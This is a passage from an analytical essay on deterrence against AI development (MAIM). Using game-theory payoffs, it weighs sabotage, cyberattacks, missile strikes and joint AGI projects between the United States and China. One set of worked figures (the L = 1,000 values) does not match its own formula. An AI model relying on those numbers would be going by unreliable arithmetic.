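Delaney lists possible Chinese attacks in order of severity, from hacking and hiring criminals to cut cables, through assassinations and missiles, to nuclear detonations high above the United States, which would destroy electronics across much of the country. The detonations might set AI back by years, so *p* would be high, but so would *c*. Missiles carry an extra risk because, as Delaney notes, Americans apparently couldn't know that a long-range missile attack from China was non-nuclear. Mueller observes that attacks small enough to conceal may also achieve less.

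Deterrence is harder than the table suggests when a rival can choose among several methods. Suppose it has three: hacking (*p* = 0.3, *c* = 2), a larger sabotage campaign (*p* = 0.5, *c* = 10) and missiles (*p* = 0.9, *c* = 40). With *qL* = 50, they improve its position by 13, 15 and 5, so it would choose the sabotage campaign. A developer that works this out expects *p* = 0.5 and goes ahead with its project. Missiles would have deterred the developer, and the rival would use them if it had no other method, but the threat isn't believable when the rival prefers the less severe sabotage campaign. If *L* were 1,000, the three methods would improve the rival's position by 148, 240 and 410. The rival would then choose missiles, and the developer would hold back if it still valued success at 100.

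Mueller points out that defences can't discourage an attack that costs almost nothing, because even a small chance of success makes it worth trying. With *c* = 0.5, a 1% chance is enough. A developer should therefore expect constant low-level sabotage however good its defences are.

Defenders also respond to threats by trying to lower *p*. But Delaney observes that moving AI projects underground or spreading them out would take the United States a lot of time and money, which might let China catch up. The threat could then succeed without an attack. Partial defences may also achieve very little because, as Mueller says, an attacker can choose the points that remain weak.

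AI progress could move *p* in either direction. A commenter on Delaney's article calculates that if training becomes three times cheaper each year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today will cost about $4 million in five years. A developer could then train it at a secret site, which would lower both *p* and the detection probability *d*. The commenter also expects AI coding agents to close security holes and replace the employees whom spies might recruit. Fearon argues that if every military system might contain hidden enemy software, commanders will be less confident that any complicated operation will work, including a strike. But if only one side could find and remove such software, that side might become more willing to attack.

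Raising the success probability *p* while holding the cost *c* fixed can be misleading. A government that buys better cyberweapons may find two years later that its rival has better defences and that *p* has fallen back to its earlier level.

### Which conclusions about strikes survive

Whatever the numbers, a strike that costs more than the expected loss it is meant to prevent is never worthwhile. The danger of moderately good sabotage is also fairly robust. In the game, there is a range of *p* in which strikes occur without deterring anyone whenever

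*c* / (*qL*) < 1 − (*k* + *h*) / (*qG*),

where *k* is the developer's cost of building and *h* is the extra harm from a strike. The range disappears only if strikes are expensive for the attacker compared with what it fears, or if the developer has a lot to lose compared with what it hopes to gain. Neither seems likely if both sides think superintelligence will decide who dominates the world.

How much each side can see may matter more than the size of any payoff. In the earlier game with *p* = 1, a rival that can watch the developer deters it completely, while a rival that can't see anything strikes 90% of the time. Barnett and Scher likewise conclude that a regime based on sabotage is stable only if each side has both enough visibility and enough ability to attack.

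Whether MAIM will work is much less certain. It depends on whether *p* is above or below a boundary that nobody can locate, whether a strike stops a project or only slows it, and the value of *L*, which is largely a matter of belief.

Whether MAIM is desirable also depends on the probabilities and values assigned to its outcomes and the alternatives. Delaney compares three outcomes: a nuclear war, a slowdown that leads to a future shared with China, and an American race to superintelligence. Suppose the race has a 50% chance of producing safe AI and a future worth 100, while a slowdown has an 80% chance of producing safe AI and a shared future worth 80. If unsafe AI is worth 0, racing has an expected value of 50 and a slowdown 64. If nuclear war is worth −100, trying to force a slowdown is better than racing only if the risk of war is below about 8.5%. If the race had a 70% chance of producing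 safe AI, it would be better even if MAIM carried no risk of war.

Much of the practical advice therefore depends on which outcome someone prefers. According to Delaney, people who want MAIM to work should build data centres in remote places and stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, while people who want the United States to race should harden its projects and threaten severe retaliation. Mueller mentions that putting likely targets near civilians, the opposite of what MAIM's proponents recommend, can make a threat of retaliation more believable.

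A few measures look good either way. Delaney lists research on verifying agreements, research on making AI safe, and efforts to make the American government more aware of AI risks. The last could backfire, because a government that takes AI more seriously may also be quicker to attack someone else's project. Mueller calls the ability to identify covert attackers "unequivocally desirable". That is right for a country that wants to prevent attacks on itself, but the same ability would weaken deterrence that relies on anonymous sabotage. If victims of the covert operation in the previous section could always identify the attacker, instead of half the time, the operation's risk of war would double to 1% and its cost would rise from 10 to 15.

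Frelinger and Mueller recommend resilience whatever course AGI takes. But resilience can move a project from "deterred" to "strike" or "race", so someone who mainly fears superintelligence should be more cautious about resilience than someone who mainly fears war.

### Which conclusions about joint projects survive

The case for sharing the prize is stronger than the case for any particular share. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows that giving the runner-up part of the prize can close the "suicide region", in which players deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it. By the paper's formulas, the necessary share is

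*E* / (*I* + 2*E*),

where *I* is the cost of deployment and *E* is the expected loss from catastrophe. In the earlier example, with *I* = 10 and *E* = 20, it is 40%. Doubling the size of the catastrophe raises it to 44%. However bad the catastrophe is, the share never reaches half.

This result assumes the winner keeps its promise. The paper also proposes making whoever deploys an unsafe AGI liable for the damage, but that would require a court whose judgments both superpowers obeyed.

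In the 12 "race" cells of the first table, the threat of strikes gives the leader no reason to share. The threat is therefore a good argument for a joint project if strikes cost 10 and work half the time, but not if they cost 60.

When *L* is 1,000, the rival would strike in nearly every cell, so the leader has a strong reason to offer a deal, but the rival would also lose much more if the leader reneged. With *p* = 0.8 and *c* = 10, the formula for the smallest acceptable share allows a deal at a reneging risk of up to 0.7 when *L* is 100, but only up to 0.16 when *L* is 1,000, even if the leader gives away the whole project. If the benefits of success are also ten times larger, the limit rises to 0.61.

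So it matters whether AI mostly creates wealth, which partners can divide, or the power to dominate. In the second case, lowering the reneging risk *r* is far more valuable than offering a bigger share. With *L* = 1,000 and *G* = 100, cutting *r* by 0.1 is worth 100 to the rival, twice the expected value of owning the entire project.
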